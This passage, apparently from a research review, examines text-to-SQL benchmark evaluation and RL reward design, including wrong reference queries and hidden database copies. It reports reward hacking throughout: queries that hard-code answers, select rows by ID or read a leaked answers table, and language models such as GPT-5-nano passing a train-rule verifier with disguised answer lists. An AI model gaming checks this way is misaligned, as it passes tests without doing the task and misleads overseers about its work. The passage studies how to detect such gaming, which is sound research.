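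The share of queries that the solver could not handle was far larger on Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complicated queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues used 135 of its questions to test GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a system called OmniSQL. When the solver's check was added, OmniSQL's score fell from 34.1 to 22.2 per cent and GPT-5's from 42.2 to 36.3 per cent. The solver could not handle 39 per cent of OmniSQL's passing queries and 49 per cent of GPT-5's. Among those it could handle, it found differences for 16 of OmniSQL's 28 and 8 of GPT-5's 29, so the fall in the scores probably understates the disagreement. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which compute something for each row from a group of related rows, such as its rank.

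### Databases that could not occur

A solver doesn't check whether values are realistic, so it may produce a database with a patient born in the year 1000, or a bank account whose type is a meaningless string of digits. If two queries differ only on databases that could never exist, the difference hardly matters to a user.

*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts patterns from BIRD's stored databases and restricts the solver to databases that fit them. The patterns include the range of numbers in a column, its list of categories and whether any of its values are missing. In this later run, CSC-32B scored 60.10 per cent without the patterns and 63.43 per cent with them. The patterns narrowed the gap between this score and its official test score from 11.2 points to 7.9, so unrealistic databases explain less than half of the original gap.

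However, some patterns in the stored data are only coincidences. One BIRD question asks about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The reference query also accepts an income of exactly 8,000, while one system's query does not. Incomes in the stored database run from 8,110 to 12,541, so neither the official test nor a solver restricted to that range could reveal the difference, even though a district could have an average income of 8,000.

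Tremante and colleagues used a language model to judge which patterns would hold outside the stored data. The model kept 1,916 of the 6,264 patterns and loosened the income range, and the solver then found the difference. Users can also choose the patterns themselves.

*SQLoom* (2026) starts from real data instead. It copies part of the database and changes the copy where the queries are likely to disagree, for example by inserting a 2 when a condition is "at least 2". This keeps most values realistic, but when it finds no difference, the queries may still differ on some small database it did not try.

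In the income example, the system's query was right and the reference was wrong, because "exceeds" excludes 8,000. The system still loses the point if the search treats the reference as correct.

### When the reference is wrong

Klopfenstein and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of CSC-32B's queries for which the search had found a database where the query and its reference gave different results, and checked the cause of each difference by hand. Only 13 (26 per cent) were mainly the system's error. In another five the question was ambiguous, which leaves 32 in which the reference was wrong.

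The search also found 36 questions on which all ten systems had passed the official test but all ten queries differed from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in only two. Unanimous disagreement was therefore a good sign here that the human-written reference was wrong, although a vote among programs can favour a wrong reading, as it did with "There are 2 black blocks".

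One of the wrong references answers a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of anti-ribonuclear protein. In the laboratory table, results of `-` and `+-` both count as normal. The reference was supposed to exclude both, but its condition reads `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite, the database program that runs it, treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `-` and counts patients with `+-` as abnormal. CSC-32B's query uses `NOT rnp IN ('-', '+-')`, which excludes both.

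On the stored database, both queries return 28 August 1989. SpotIt showed that they differ by using one patient, born on 1 January 1000, whose only result is `+-`. The reference returns that date of birth, and CSC-32B's query correctly returns nothing. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference.

The official test correctly accepted a correct query even though the reference query is wrong. The stored database contains no younger patient with a `+-` result, so both queries returned the right answer. A more thorough comparison against the same reference rejected the correct query, because it included database states in which the reference fails. Better coverage therefore makes the score more accurate only where the reference is right.

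Some of the other wrong references contain simpler mistakes. One question asks which country's petrol station had the first paying customer on a certain day, but its reference sorts the transactions from latest to earliest and takes the top one, which is the last customer. Another reference is wrong because it follows a hint that gives the normal range of uric acid as above 6.5, although normal levels for women are at or below that value.

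### When the question has two readings

Another question asks how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, were later diagnosed with Behcet disease, and did not stay in hospital. The reference query uses `COUNT`, and CSC-32B's uses `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)`. Both return 2 on the stored database.

The difference matters when a patient has had more than one qualifying examination. The queries join patients to their examinations, so a patient with two appears in two rows. The reference counts that patient twice, while CSC-32B's query counts them once. Klopfenstein and colleagues regard both as defensible, since the person asking might want to know the hospital's workload or how many people were affected.

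The second reading seems more natural, since the question says "how many male patients". Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, are less lenient about this kind of code and treat a missing `DISTINCT` inside a count as a recurring mistake in BIRD's references. Whether a reference is considered wrong or the question ambiguous therefore depends partly on who is judging.

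The manual check suggests that genuine errors explain only a small part of the fall in CSC-32B's score. If 26 per cent of its 207 separated queries were genuine errors, that would be about 54 queries, or 3.5 percentage points instead of 13.5. The sample of 50 is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 40 per cent, but even 40 per cent would account for only about five points. The 13.5 points measure how often the system's query disagrees with a particular program, which is probably much more often than it disagrees with the meaning of the question.

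### Correcting the references

SpotIt examined only queries that had passed the official test, so it could not find correct queries that the test had rejected. Klopfenstein and colleagues suspect there are many. On 294 questions, CSC-32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed the official test. If most of the reference queries for those questions are wrong too, even a perfect system could not score much above 80 per cent.

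An audit by Jin and colleagues supports this suspicion. An AI agent ran test queries on the databases and flagged possible errors, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found a problem in 263 of 498 questions (52.8 per cent) from a smaller version of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 (62.8 per cent) from a version of Spider 2.0. These counts include ambiguous questions, which made up about 30 per cent of the faulty examples in BIRD. The most common problem was a misunderstanding of the data. For example, some reference queries calculated an event's budget from a single row, although an event can have several budget rows that need to be added up.

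They then corrected a random sample of 100 questions from the full development set and scored 16 systems again. They changed 48 examples, mostly by rewriting the reference, and often by rewording the question or its hint too. In six cases they also added records to the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass by accident. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong.

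In the sample that Jin and colleagues corrected, a system called CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader dropped to seventh. The old ranking was only weakly related to the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.32. In Klopfenstein and colleagues' study, CHESS had fallen from 63.62 to 52.35 per cent. The two studies used different questions, but whether CHESS's score rose or fell depended largely on whether anyone had corrected the references.

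Part of this rise may come from clearer questions, which would help any system. The reviewers also revised examples over up to three rounds to reach agreement with the AI agent, so the corrections could favour interpretations that language models tend to produce. Still, of the 12 CHESS queries that became right when only the reference changed, 11 matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the old reference had left out `DISTINCT`.

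Wrong references can also reward a system for making the same mistake. SFT CodeS-15B, one of the systems that lost points after the corrections, had left out `DISTINCT` in two of the same places as the human annotator, and the official test had counted both queries as correct. Using such a test as the reward in training would reinforce that mistake.

In November 2025, BIRD (2025) released a new development set with clearer questions, more accurate hints and corrected queries. The SpotIt results come from the earlier version.

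### When the definition changes

A reference query can also become wrong without anyone editing it. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that subtracts refunds from the month in which it pays them, then switches to subtracting them from the month of the original sale. An old query for January's sales still gives the right figure if nobody has received a refund. But if the company refunds a January sale in February, the old query doesn't subtract that refund from January's sales, so its figure is too high under the new rule.

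Zhu and colleagues tested 192 pairings of a query with a definition. They found 144 in which the query did not follow the definition, and 63 of those still gave the right figure on the current data. Their method builds small sets of accounts in which the old and new rules should give different results. With eight sets per query, it detected 137 of the 144, compared with 127 when it tried the sets in a generic order. The method rejected none of the 36 pairings that had agreed on every test, and the remaining 12 pairings were unresolved.

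The test databases must contain only accounts that the company's rules allow. A refund larger than the original payment might make two queries return different results, but the rules forbid such a refund, so the difference would not be evidence that a query was wrong. The method also needs the version of the definition that the user wants, because someone may deliberately ask for last year's figures under last year's rules. Zhu and colleagues assume that the company has approved the definition. Agreement between two programs cannot establish that the company has approved the right rule.

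## Training a database agent: hidden copies of the database in the reward

SpotIt uses its separating databases to grade systems that have finished training. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, add extra databases to the training reward. They first checked the new reward on thousands of queries known to be right or wrong, then used it to train a small language model. The reward was much harder to exploit than the usual one, but the model trained on it answered new questions no better.

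### Ten customers and ten orders

One question was how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025. The agent wrote a query that counted distinct orders instead. In the database the agent could see, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned full reward. In a changed copy, two customers had placed five orders between them, so the correct answer was 12 but the agent's query returned 15.

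Call the visible database D₀ and the hidden copies D₁ to D_K. Let C_k be 1 if the agent's query and the reference query return the same result on D_k, and 0 if they don't. The usual single-database reward is

R_single = C₀.

The strict form of the hidden-copy reward requires a match everywhere:

R_strict = C₀ × C₁ × … × C_K.

The mean form gives partial credit for the share of copies that match:

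R_mean = C₀ × (C₁ + … + C_K) / K.

K is usually 2. The agent can run queries on D₀ while it works, but it never sees the copies, and only its final query runs on them. A query that fails on D₀ earns nothing under any of the three rewards.

A program makes each copy with a single edit to the data the question is about, and the edit follows the rules of the business. Answer-changing edits, such as adding customers who bought groceries, expose a query that hard-codes the old answer or picks out the right rows by their identification numbers. Answer-preserving edits add rows that a query with a particular mistake would mishandle. A second order for an existing customer exposes double counting, and a payment split into two instalments exposes a join that repeats rows. Cancelled orders expose a missing filter, and outdated records expose a query that fails to pick the latest record.

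Suppose that one copy gives an existing grocery customer a second order, and another adds two new customers with one order each.

| Query | Visible database | Second order added | Two customers added | Strict reward | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts customers (correct) | 10 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts orders | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always returns 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

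Each copy exposes one of the two wrong queries and misses the other, so the reward needs both kinds of edit.

In 2016, people had to work out the answer for every invented table. Here the reference query computes it, and the copies add only about a millisecond of processor time per attempt. However, a wrong reference query gives wrong answers on the copies too. Rai and colleagues leave that problem outside the reward's scope, though they compared each of their own reference queries with a separate implementation of the same question.

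### Checking the reward before training

The audit used 1,302 questions about synthetic shop databases. For these questions, Rai and colleagues assembled 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 queries with realistic bugs of 13 types, and 2,839 deliberate hacks. Of the hacks, 1,302 return the answer as a constant, 1,302 return no rows, and 235 select rows by identification number. The table gives the share of each group that earned full reward.

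| Check | Buggy queries | Hacks | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible database, ignoring repeated rows | 37.5% | 54.1% | 100% |
| Visible database, counting repeated rows | 29.5% | 54.1% | 100% |
| The same, plus two randomly chosen copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| The same, plus copies chosen to expose these bugs | 1.5% | 2.0% | 100% |

The 54.1 per cent consists of every constant and every query that used identification numbers. The queries that return no rows all failed, because the audit left out questions whose correct answer is empty. With the random copies, no constant earned full reward. The 1.9 per cent consists of 54 queries that selected rows by identification number and still earned full reward because their answer-changing copy happened to keep the same numbers.

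The copies were less effective against ordinary bugs. Rai and colleagues aimed to halve the share of buggy queries that earned full reward, and they cut it by 43 per cent. A random answer-preserving copy tests for one kind of mistake, which may not be the one in the query. One bug, for instance, counts all customers, including those who never ordered anything. Forty per cent of queries with this bug earned full reward both before and after the copies were added.

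The 1.5 per cent figure is optimistic because the copies were chosen using the list of bugs. A fairer test used copies from a separate generator that had no information about the bug types. With those, 17.2 per cent of buggy queries and 2.3 per cent of hacks earned full reward, about the same as with the random copies. But any generator can miss a type of mistake if its edits never change the data that would reveal it. Queries with errors at the edges of a date range earned full reward 92.1 per cent of the time until Rai and colleagues added a copy that moves orders to the start and end of the year, which lowered the figure to 32.9 per cent.

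They also found a flaw in a publicly available reward for database agents, which its maintainers have since fixed.

### Why a bigger database doesn't stop exploits

A simpler remedy would be to use one larger database. This catches far more buggy queries, but every constant and every query that selected rows by number still earned full reward. With 50 customers in the database, 29.2 per cent of buggy queries passed, compared with 0.8 per cent with 500 customers and 0.24 per cent with 5,000. A database of 150 customers, the combined size of the original and two copies, let through 7.8 per cent, less than half as many as the random copies did.

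Rai and colleagues conclude that "size catches accidents, not exploits". A buggy query passes by accident when the data lack the rows that would expose it. For example, a query that counts orders instead of buyers gives the right number only if every buyer placed exactly one order. If each buyer has a 0.9 probability of placing exactly one order, independently of the others, the query passes with probability 35 per cent for ten buyers and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred.

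The agent can exploit the reward by running a correct query on the visible database, reading the answer, and writing that number into its final query. The match isn't a coincidence, so it will occur however many rows the visible database has. To expose the exploit, the trainer needs to run the final query on a database that the agent has not seen and that has a different correct answer.

A larger database also helps less than these figures suggest when a question concerns a small part of the data. A database with millions of orders may still contain only ten buyers in a particular town and year.

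### Three training runs that disagree

Rai and colleagues first trained Tiny Aya Global, a language model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 353 scripted examples of how to explore a database and write a query. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning with the single-database reward and, separately, 60 steps with the mean form of the hidden-copy reward, keeping everything else the same. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and other chance elements of training.

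The test had 331 questions of kinds that were not in the training set, with eight attempts at each. An answer counted as verified if it matched the reference on the original database and on four new copies. The last column gives the difference on Spider, an older public benchmark. Differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Seed | Single-database reward, verified | Hidden-copy reward, verified | Difference | Difference on Spider |
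|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

The model's verified accuracy was 9.4 per cent before reinforcement learning. Training with the hidden-copy reward lowered it slightly with every seed, while the single-database reward raised it with two seeds and lowered it with one. These results do not show that hidden copies are harmful, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two rewards, allowing for variation between seeds, runs from −13.7 to +7.3 points. With seed 1 alone, the hidden-copy reward did slightly better than the single-database reward.

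The Spider result is just as uncertain. Its score uses sets of test databases from Zhong, Yu and Klein's *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020). They made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and kept random databases on which the changed queries gave different results from the original. The models trained on hidden copies scored 29.3 per cent, and those trained with the single-database reward scored 27.8. The interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to +6.4 points, and Rai and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. The starting model already scored 29.1, so most of the gap arises because the single-database reward made the model worse on Spider.

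### Too few attempts on which the rewards differed

Rai and colleagues think the copies made little difference because the two rewards rarely disagreed. In the main runs, 84 to 88 per cent of training attempts passed on the visible database, and only 5 to 8 per cent of those passes were lucky, so the rewards differed on about 5 to 7 per cent of attempts.

The training algorithm weakened the signal further. It was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question, here six. Each attempt gets an advantage of

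A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group),

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose all six queries pass on the visible database, one of them by luck. With the single-database reward, all six earn 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. With the strict hidden-copy reward, the lucky query gets an advantage of −2.24 and each of the others gets +0.45. But if all six queries contain the same lucky mistake, they all earn 0, and again the model learns nothing.

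In one hidden-copy run, only 28 of the 240 groups had any difference in reward between attempts. The single-database reward would have produced a difference in 26 groups for the same attempts. The model therefore had nothing to learn from in nearly nine out of ten groups under either reward.

The agent also did not show the behaviour against which hidden copies had improved the reward most in the audit, from 54.1 to 1.9 per cent. Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong answers from the test and found no hacks. And 214 of the 331 test questions involved outdated records, which no training question covered, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle them under either reward.

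A further experiment suggests that a weak signal is not the whole explanation. Rai and colleagues trained on 36 hard questions on which 89 per cent of the starting model's passes were lucky, with one seed and this time using the strict form. Under the single-database reward, the share of attempts that passed by luck rose from 58.8 to 72.9 per cent. Under the hidden-copy reward, it stayed at about 53 per cent. The copies stopped the lucky queries from spreading but did not raise verified accuracy on the test, which was 6.3 per cent with them and 7.1 per cent without. Perhaps the model wrote too few correct queries on these questions for training to reinforce.

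They also tried to provoke an exploit by adding a table of saved reports to each database, with the correct answers to half of that database's questions. In the hidden copies this table was out of date. The model never read the table on its own, so they added examples of reading it to 35 of the scripted lessons. It then read the table in 16.9 per cent of test attempts. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.1 per cent with the single-database reward and 1.5 per cent with the hidden copies. Under the single-database reward, attempts that read the table earned an average of 0.65, while other attempts earned 0.88, so even a reward that could not detect the exploit discouraged it. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that the damage from errors planted in a checker depended on how much reward the model gained from them. The hidden copies might matter more on questions that an agent can't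 solve honestly.

Zhang's experiment with leaky programming tests also found almost no effect on new tasks, although Gupta and Joshi say those tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

### Comparing results more strictly

A different improvement to the reward did produce a better agent. In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) kept the single visible database and changed how they compared results. BIRD's usual comparison ignores repeated rows and row order. Their comparison counts repeated rows, checks row order when the reference query sorts its results, and accepts columns in any order.

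The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each comparison as the reward. Accuracy on BIRD rose from 63.7 to 66.7 per cent when measured by the strict comparison, but only from 69.2 to 69.6 per cent when measured by the usual one. The model trained on the usual comparison had trouble with questions that need `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, which that comparison cannot check properly.

A gain of three points could be chance if training runs vary as much here as they did for Rai and colleagues, but the improvement appeared where one would expect it. Leaving out a necessary `DISTINCT` is also a single mistake that can earn undeserved reward on many questions, whereas a lucky match usually depends on the data behind one question. In Rai and colleagues' audit, all 203 queries with this mistake earned full reward when the comparison ignored repeated rows. The share fell to 28.6 per cent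 when the comparison counted repeated rows, and to 7.4 per cent with hidden copies added.

### The Reward Blindness theorem

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, propose a general way to predict which errors a reward can remove. For a type of error e, let σ_e be 1 if a query contains the error and 0 if it doesn't. They define the sensitivity of a reward R to that error as

RES(R, e) = | E[R | σ_e = 1] − E[R | σ_e = 0] |,

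the gap between the average reward of queries with the error and the average reward of queries without it.

The theorem concerns training methods that compare each query's reward R with a baseline b, the average reward of all queries. If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error and queries without it have the same average reward, which must equal b. So R − b averages zero in both groups, and training has no overall tendency to make the error more or less common.

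Individual queries within each group may still earn more or less than the baseline. The error can therefore become more or less frequent if it tends to occur with something else that affects the reward, as Nair and colleagues acknowledge.

A simulation illustrates the theorem without using a language model. The simulated policy consists of two probabilities, which start at 0.3 for an error in a filter and 0.2 for an error in a join. Filter errors change the result nine times in ten, and join errors never do. After 2,000 training steps with a reward for matching results, the probability of a filter error had fallen to 0.004, while the probability of a join error was still 0.20. In another version, 30 per cent of join errors changed the result, and the probability of a join error fell to 0.054 after 500 steps.

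The simulation confirms the algebra but is weak evidence of how a real model would behave, because it makes the two kinds of error independent. Suppose that, on the grocery question, an agent correctly counts customers in 20 per cent of attempts, counts orders in 30 per cent, and writes a query that fails on the visible database in the remaining 50 per cent. Under the single-database reward, attempts that count orders earn 1 on average and all the others earn 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, so the sensitivity is 0.71 rather than zero. Training will make counting orders more common and failing queries less common, just as it made the spurious programs more common in SCONE.

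Under the strict hidden-copy reward, attempts that count orders earn 0 and the others still average 0.29, so the sensitivity is only 0.29. The reward that encourages the mistake therefore has a higher sensitivity than the one that discourages it, because sensitivity is defined as an absolute value and doesn't show the direction of the effect. Nair and colleagues state that a reward for matching results has zero sensitivity to every error that leaves the result unchanged. That is true when the error is unrelated to whatever else decides the reward, as in their simulation. It is usually too optimistic for a lucky mistake, which the reward may reinforce.

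### Errors that no database can reveal

It also matters whether an error leaves the query's result unchanged on one database or on all of them. If a supposed error never changes the result on any database, the query means the same as the correct one, and a reward for meaning should treat them alike.

Some of Nair and colleagues' examples of silent errors are matters of style or speed, such as an unnecessary subquery that is equivalent to a simpler query, or `GROUP BY` used in place of `DISTINCT` with identical output. But they also list an error of meaning, in which a query reads the wrong column and that column happens to contain the right value. A database with different values in the two columns would expose this error.

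Nair and colleagues open with the question "How many female students are enrolled?" The reference query reads only the table of students, while the other query also joins the tables of enrolments and courses. They object to the extra joins because they make the query slower and more likely to break if the tables change. The joins may also make the answer wrong. A student who takes two courses would appear twice after the join, so a plain count would be too high. The two queries would then give different answers on a hidden copy of the database in which one student takes a second course.

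Nair and colleagues suggest adding automatic error detectors to the reward. These can penalise a slow query that gives the right answer on every database, which no number of hidden copies can do, so a designer who cares about speed needs an extra term of this kind. But a detector that flags unusual joins does not distinguish those that are merely slow from those that would give wrong answers on other data. For one leading system, nearly half of the joins the detector flagged were in queries that returned the correct result.

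### A solver in the reward

In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a larger model earns reward for a query that does not match the reference on every database. They trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, with their method, ReViSQL. Whenever a query returned the right result on the visible database, they used VeriEQL, the solver-based tool by He and colleagues that SpotIt builds on, to search for a database on which the query and the reference return different results. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL found such a database for an average of 32.8 per cent of the rewarded queries (range 28.8 to 38.4 per cent). The share did not fall as the model improved.

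One of these queries repeats the grocery example's mistake at a different level. The question is how much a customer spends on book orders on average. The reference query adds up the prices in each order and averages the totals, while the model's query averages the prices of individual books. On the visible database, each of this customer's orders contains one book, so both queries return the same result. If the customer had one order with a $10 book and another with a $10 and a $20 book, the correct average would be $20, but the model's query would return $13.33.

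Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, a shorter account of the same project, says that the reward reinforced the wrong query nearly one time in three. The measurement does not quite establish this because, as in the SpotIt study, the database on which the two queries give different results may be unrealistic, or the question may have two reasonable readings. In the SpotIt study, only about a quarter of the differences that people checked were mainly the system's error, although its reference queries had not been corrected and ReViSQL's had.

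The true share could also be higher, because the solver considered at most two rows per table and queries it could not handle within 30 seconds counted as correct. The measured figure is far above the 5 to 8 per cent of lucky passes in Rai and colleagues' main runs, which used other questions and a few prepared copies instead of a search. A reward that used the solver would therefore differ from the single-database reward much more often than theirs did.

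Zhu, Jin and colleagues built such a reward. A query earns 0 if its result on the visible database is wrong. If the result is right, the query earns 1 when the solver finds no difference and 0.8 when it finds one. They chose 0.8 instead of 0 because the solver can be unreliable. The model must also write an explanation of how it will use the hints supplied with the question, and then a check that it has used them. The reward deducts 0.1 for each of these steps that the model skips.

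These changes raised accuracy by 2.8 points to 91.4 per cent on one corrected version of a BIRD test set, and by 3.8 points to 93.8 per cent on another. Human experts score about 93 per cent on BIRD. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested the solver and the written steps only together, so the solver's own contribution is unknown.

Correcting the reference queries made a larger difference. Experts reviewed about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52 per cent of the reference queries were wrong. Training on the corrected examples with the plain single-database reward improved the model by 7.2 and 5.0 points on the two test sets. Training on 3.8 times as many original examples made it worse by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even with the solver and the written steps. One model trained on uncorrected examples used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that needed it, because it had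 learned to leave it out as the annotators had.

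## Finding the rule behind labelled trains: language models that list the answers

Rai and colleagues found no hacks in the answers they read from their small database agent, but larger language models have produced hundreds of hacks on a simpler task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, researchers showed models a set of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for the rule behind the labels. Some models often answered with a list of the eastbound trains, which classifies every labelled train correctly but doesn't help classify any others.

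### How RLVR works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at a problem, usually reasoning at length before it gives a final answer. A program checks the final answers, so nobody has to grade them by hand, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes the attempts that passed more likely. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to train models in mathematical reasoning after their initial training.

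Gupta and Joshi describe three kinds of checker. The first compares the final answer with a stored answer, the second runs the output, as with unit tests or a proof checker, and the third uses a language model to judge the output. They point out that people often treat the resulting reward as exact, and cite one project that calls exact matching unhackable.

### From a hidden rule to labelled trains

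The train tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark of about 19,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty, described in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). To make each task, a program first generates a rule, such as "the train has a red car". It then invents trains and uses the rule to label them until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. A level 1 task has two trains with one car each, while a level 20 task has 32 trains with five or six cars each. The rules grow from one condition to five over the same range.

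The model receives the labels and a list of facts about the trains, and has to write a rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A judging program runs the rule and scores it as follows:

score(H) = 1 if B ∪ H ⊨ q for every q in E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ q for every q in E⁻, and 0 otherwise.

H is the model's rule and B is the list of facts. E⁺ contains the statement "this train is eastbound" for each eastbound train, and E⁻ contains the same statement for each westbound train. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right follows from what is on its left.

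Every task therefore begins with a semantic program, the hidden rule, which could label any train. But the judge checks answers only against the labels that the rule gave to between two and 32 trains, so the reward is an example reward. Helff and colleagues call the judge a "perfect symbolic judge" and treat any two rules that pass as semantically equivalent, although the two could give different labels to every train outside those examples.

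### A rule, a list and a disguised list

The example in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* has two trains. The eastbound one, `train0`, has a red car called `car0`, and the westbound one, `train1`, has a blue car called `car1`. The table shows the intended rule and two ways of listing the answer. In Prolog, `:-` means "if", a capital letter stands for any object, and a lower-case word names a particular object or property.

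| Answer | Prolog code | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | Passes | Passes |
| A plain list | `eastbound(train0).` | Passes | Fails |
| A disguised list | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0).` | Passes | Fails |

The disguised list looks like a rule about cars, but only `train0` has `car0`. For larger tasks, semicolons, which mean "or", can join one such condition for each eastbound train. GPT-5 wrote a long answer of this kind on one task, while GPT-5-mini answered another with a plain list of ten trains.

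### Renaming the trains

The last column of the table comes from Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. A program renames every train and car throughout the task, so that `train0` might become `t1` and `car0` become `c1`. Colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same, and each train keeps its label. The program then runs the model's original answer on the renamed task. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passed with the old names and fails with the new ones.

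Both lists fail because no train is called `train0` and no car is called `car0` any more. They now classify every train as not eastbound, which is right for half the trains. In much the same way, the hidden database copies expose a query that selects rows by identification number.

The renamed task provides an extra labelled world without any new labelling, because the right answers carry over from the original. The test also needs only the model's answer, so it works on closed models whose reasoning and internal workings outsiders cannot inspect.

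### Which models wrote lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports one answer for each of 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table covers the eight model settings that the paper classes as RLVR-trained. "Correct rules" is the percentage of answers that passed with the new names, and the other columns count shortcuts.

| Model | Correct rules, % | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | All shortcuts |
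|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 79.5 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 67.8 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 54.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.0 | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 38.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

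GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, wrote 368 of the 500 shortcuts (74 per cent), so any total or average over these models mostly reflects GPT-5-nano.

If the shortcuts counted as correct, GPT-5-nano's score would rise from 47 to 84 per cent and overtake GPT-5's, which would be 82. On the hard tasks alone, GPT-5-nano would score about 77 per cent and GPT-5 about 50, although GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3 per cent of them.

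Shortcuts were far more common on difficult tasks. The medium and hard tiers account for 459 of the 500 shortcuts, and for 128 of the 132 from models other than GPT-5-nano. Part of the reason is that models fail to find the rule more often on those tasks. When GPT-5-nano found no correct rule, it wrote a shortcut for about 57 per cent of tasks in the easy tier, 67 per cent in the medium tier and 76 per cent in the hard tier. It therefore became more likely to write a list when it had no rule, but this increase was proportionally much smaller than the rise in its number of shortcuts, from 37 to 184.

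Models that fail to find the rule do not always list the answers, however. At high effort, GPT-5 gave no correct rule for about 183 tasks and GPT-5-mini for about 205, but GPT-5 wrote four shortcuts and GPT-5-mini wrote 83. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* suggests that smaller models have a weaker internal representation of what the task is for, but this is a guess because the test checks only final answers.

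### Does more reasoning produce more lists?

GPT-5-mini wrote no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. It also found many more correct rules as effort increased, which left fewer tasks where it might list the answers instead. The share of its unsolved tasks that ended in a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to 10 per cent at medium and 40 per cent at high.

Other models do not show the same steady rise. AIML-TUDA, the machine-learning laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives results for several models at three levels of effort in its *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*.

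| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |

All four models wrote more shortcuts at medium effort than at low, but only GPT-5-mini wrote even more at high effort. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, solved more tasks at high effort and wrote far fewer lists. GPT-5-nano's decline in shortcuts is harder to interpret, because the share of its answers with valid syntax also fell, from 99 to 85 per cent.

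A possible but untested explanation for the rise from low to medium is that a model with little time submits its first idea for a rule. With more time, it can test its ideas against the trains, and if they fail, a list is the only answer certain to fit. With still more time, some models find the real rule.

### Is RLVR responsible?

The abstract of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes shortcuts as specific to RLVR-trained models. The eight models it classes as not RLVR-trained, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, wrote no shortcuts. But the classification of the OpenAI models is an assumption, because OpenAI does not publish enough about their training. OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B, whose training is public, were trained with RLVR and also wrote no shortcuts.

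OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative because it had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B, but more of it. It wrote 13 shortcuts, while the earlier model wrote none, and it also found fewer correct rules. This fits the idea that longer training on an imperfect reward leads to more shortcuts, but the evidence is only one pair of models and 13 answers.

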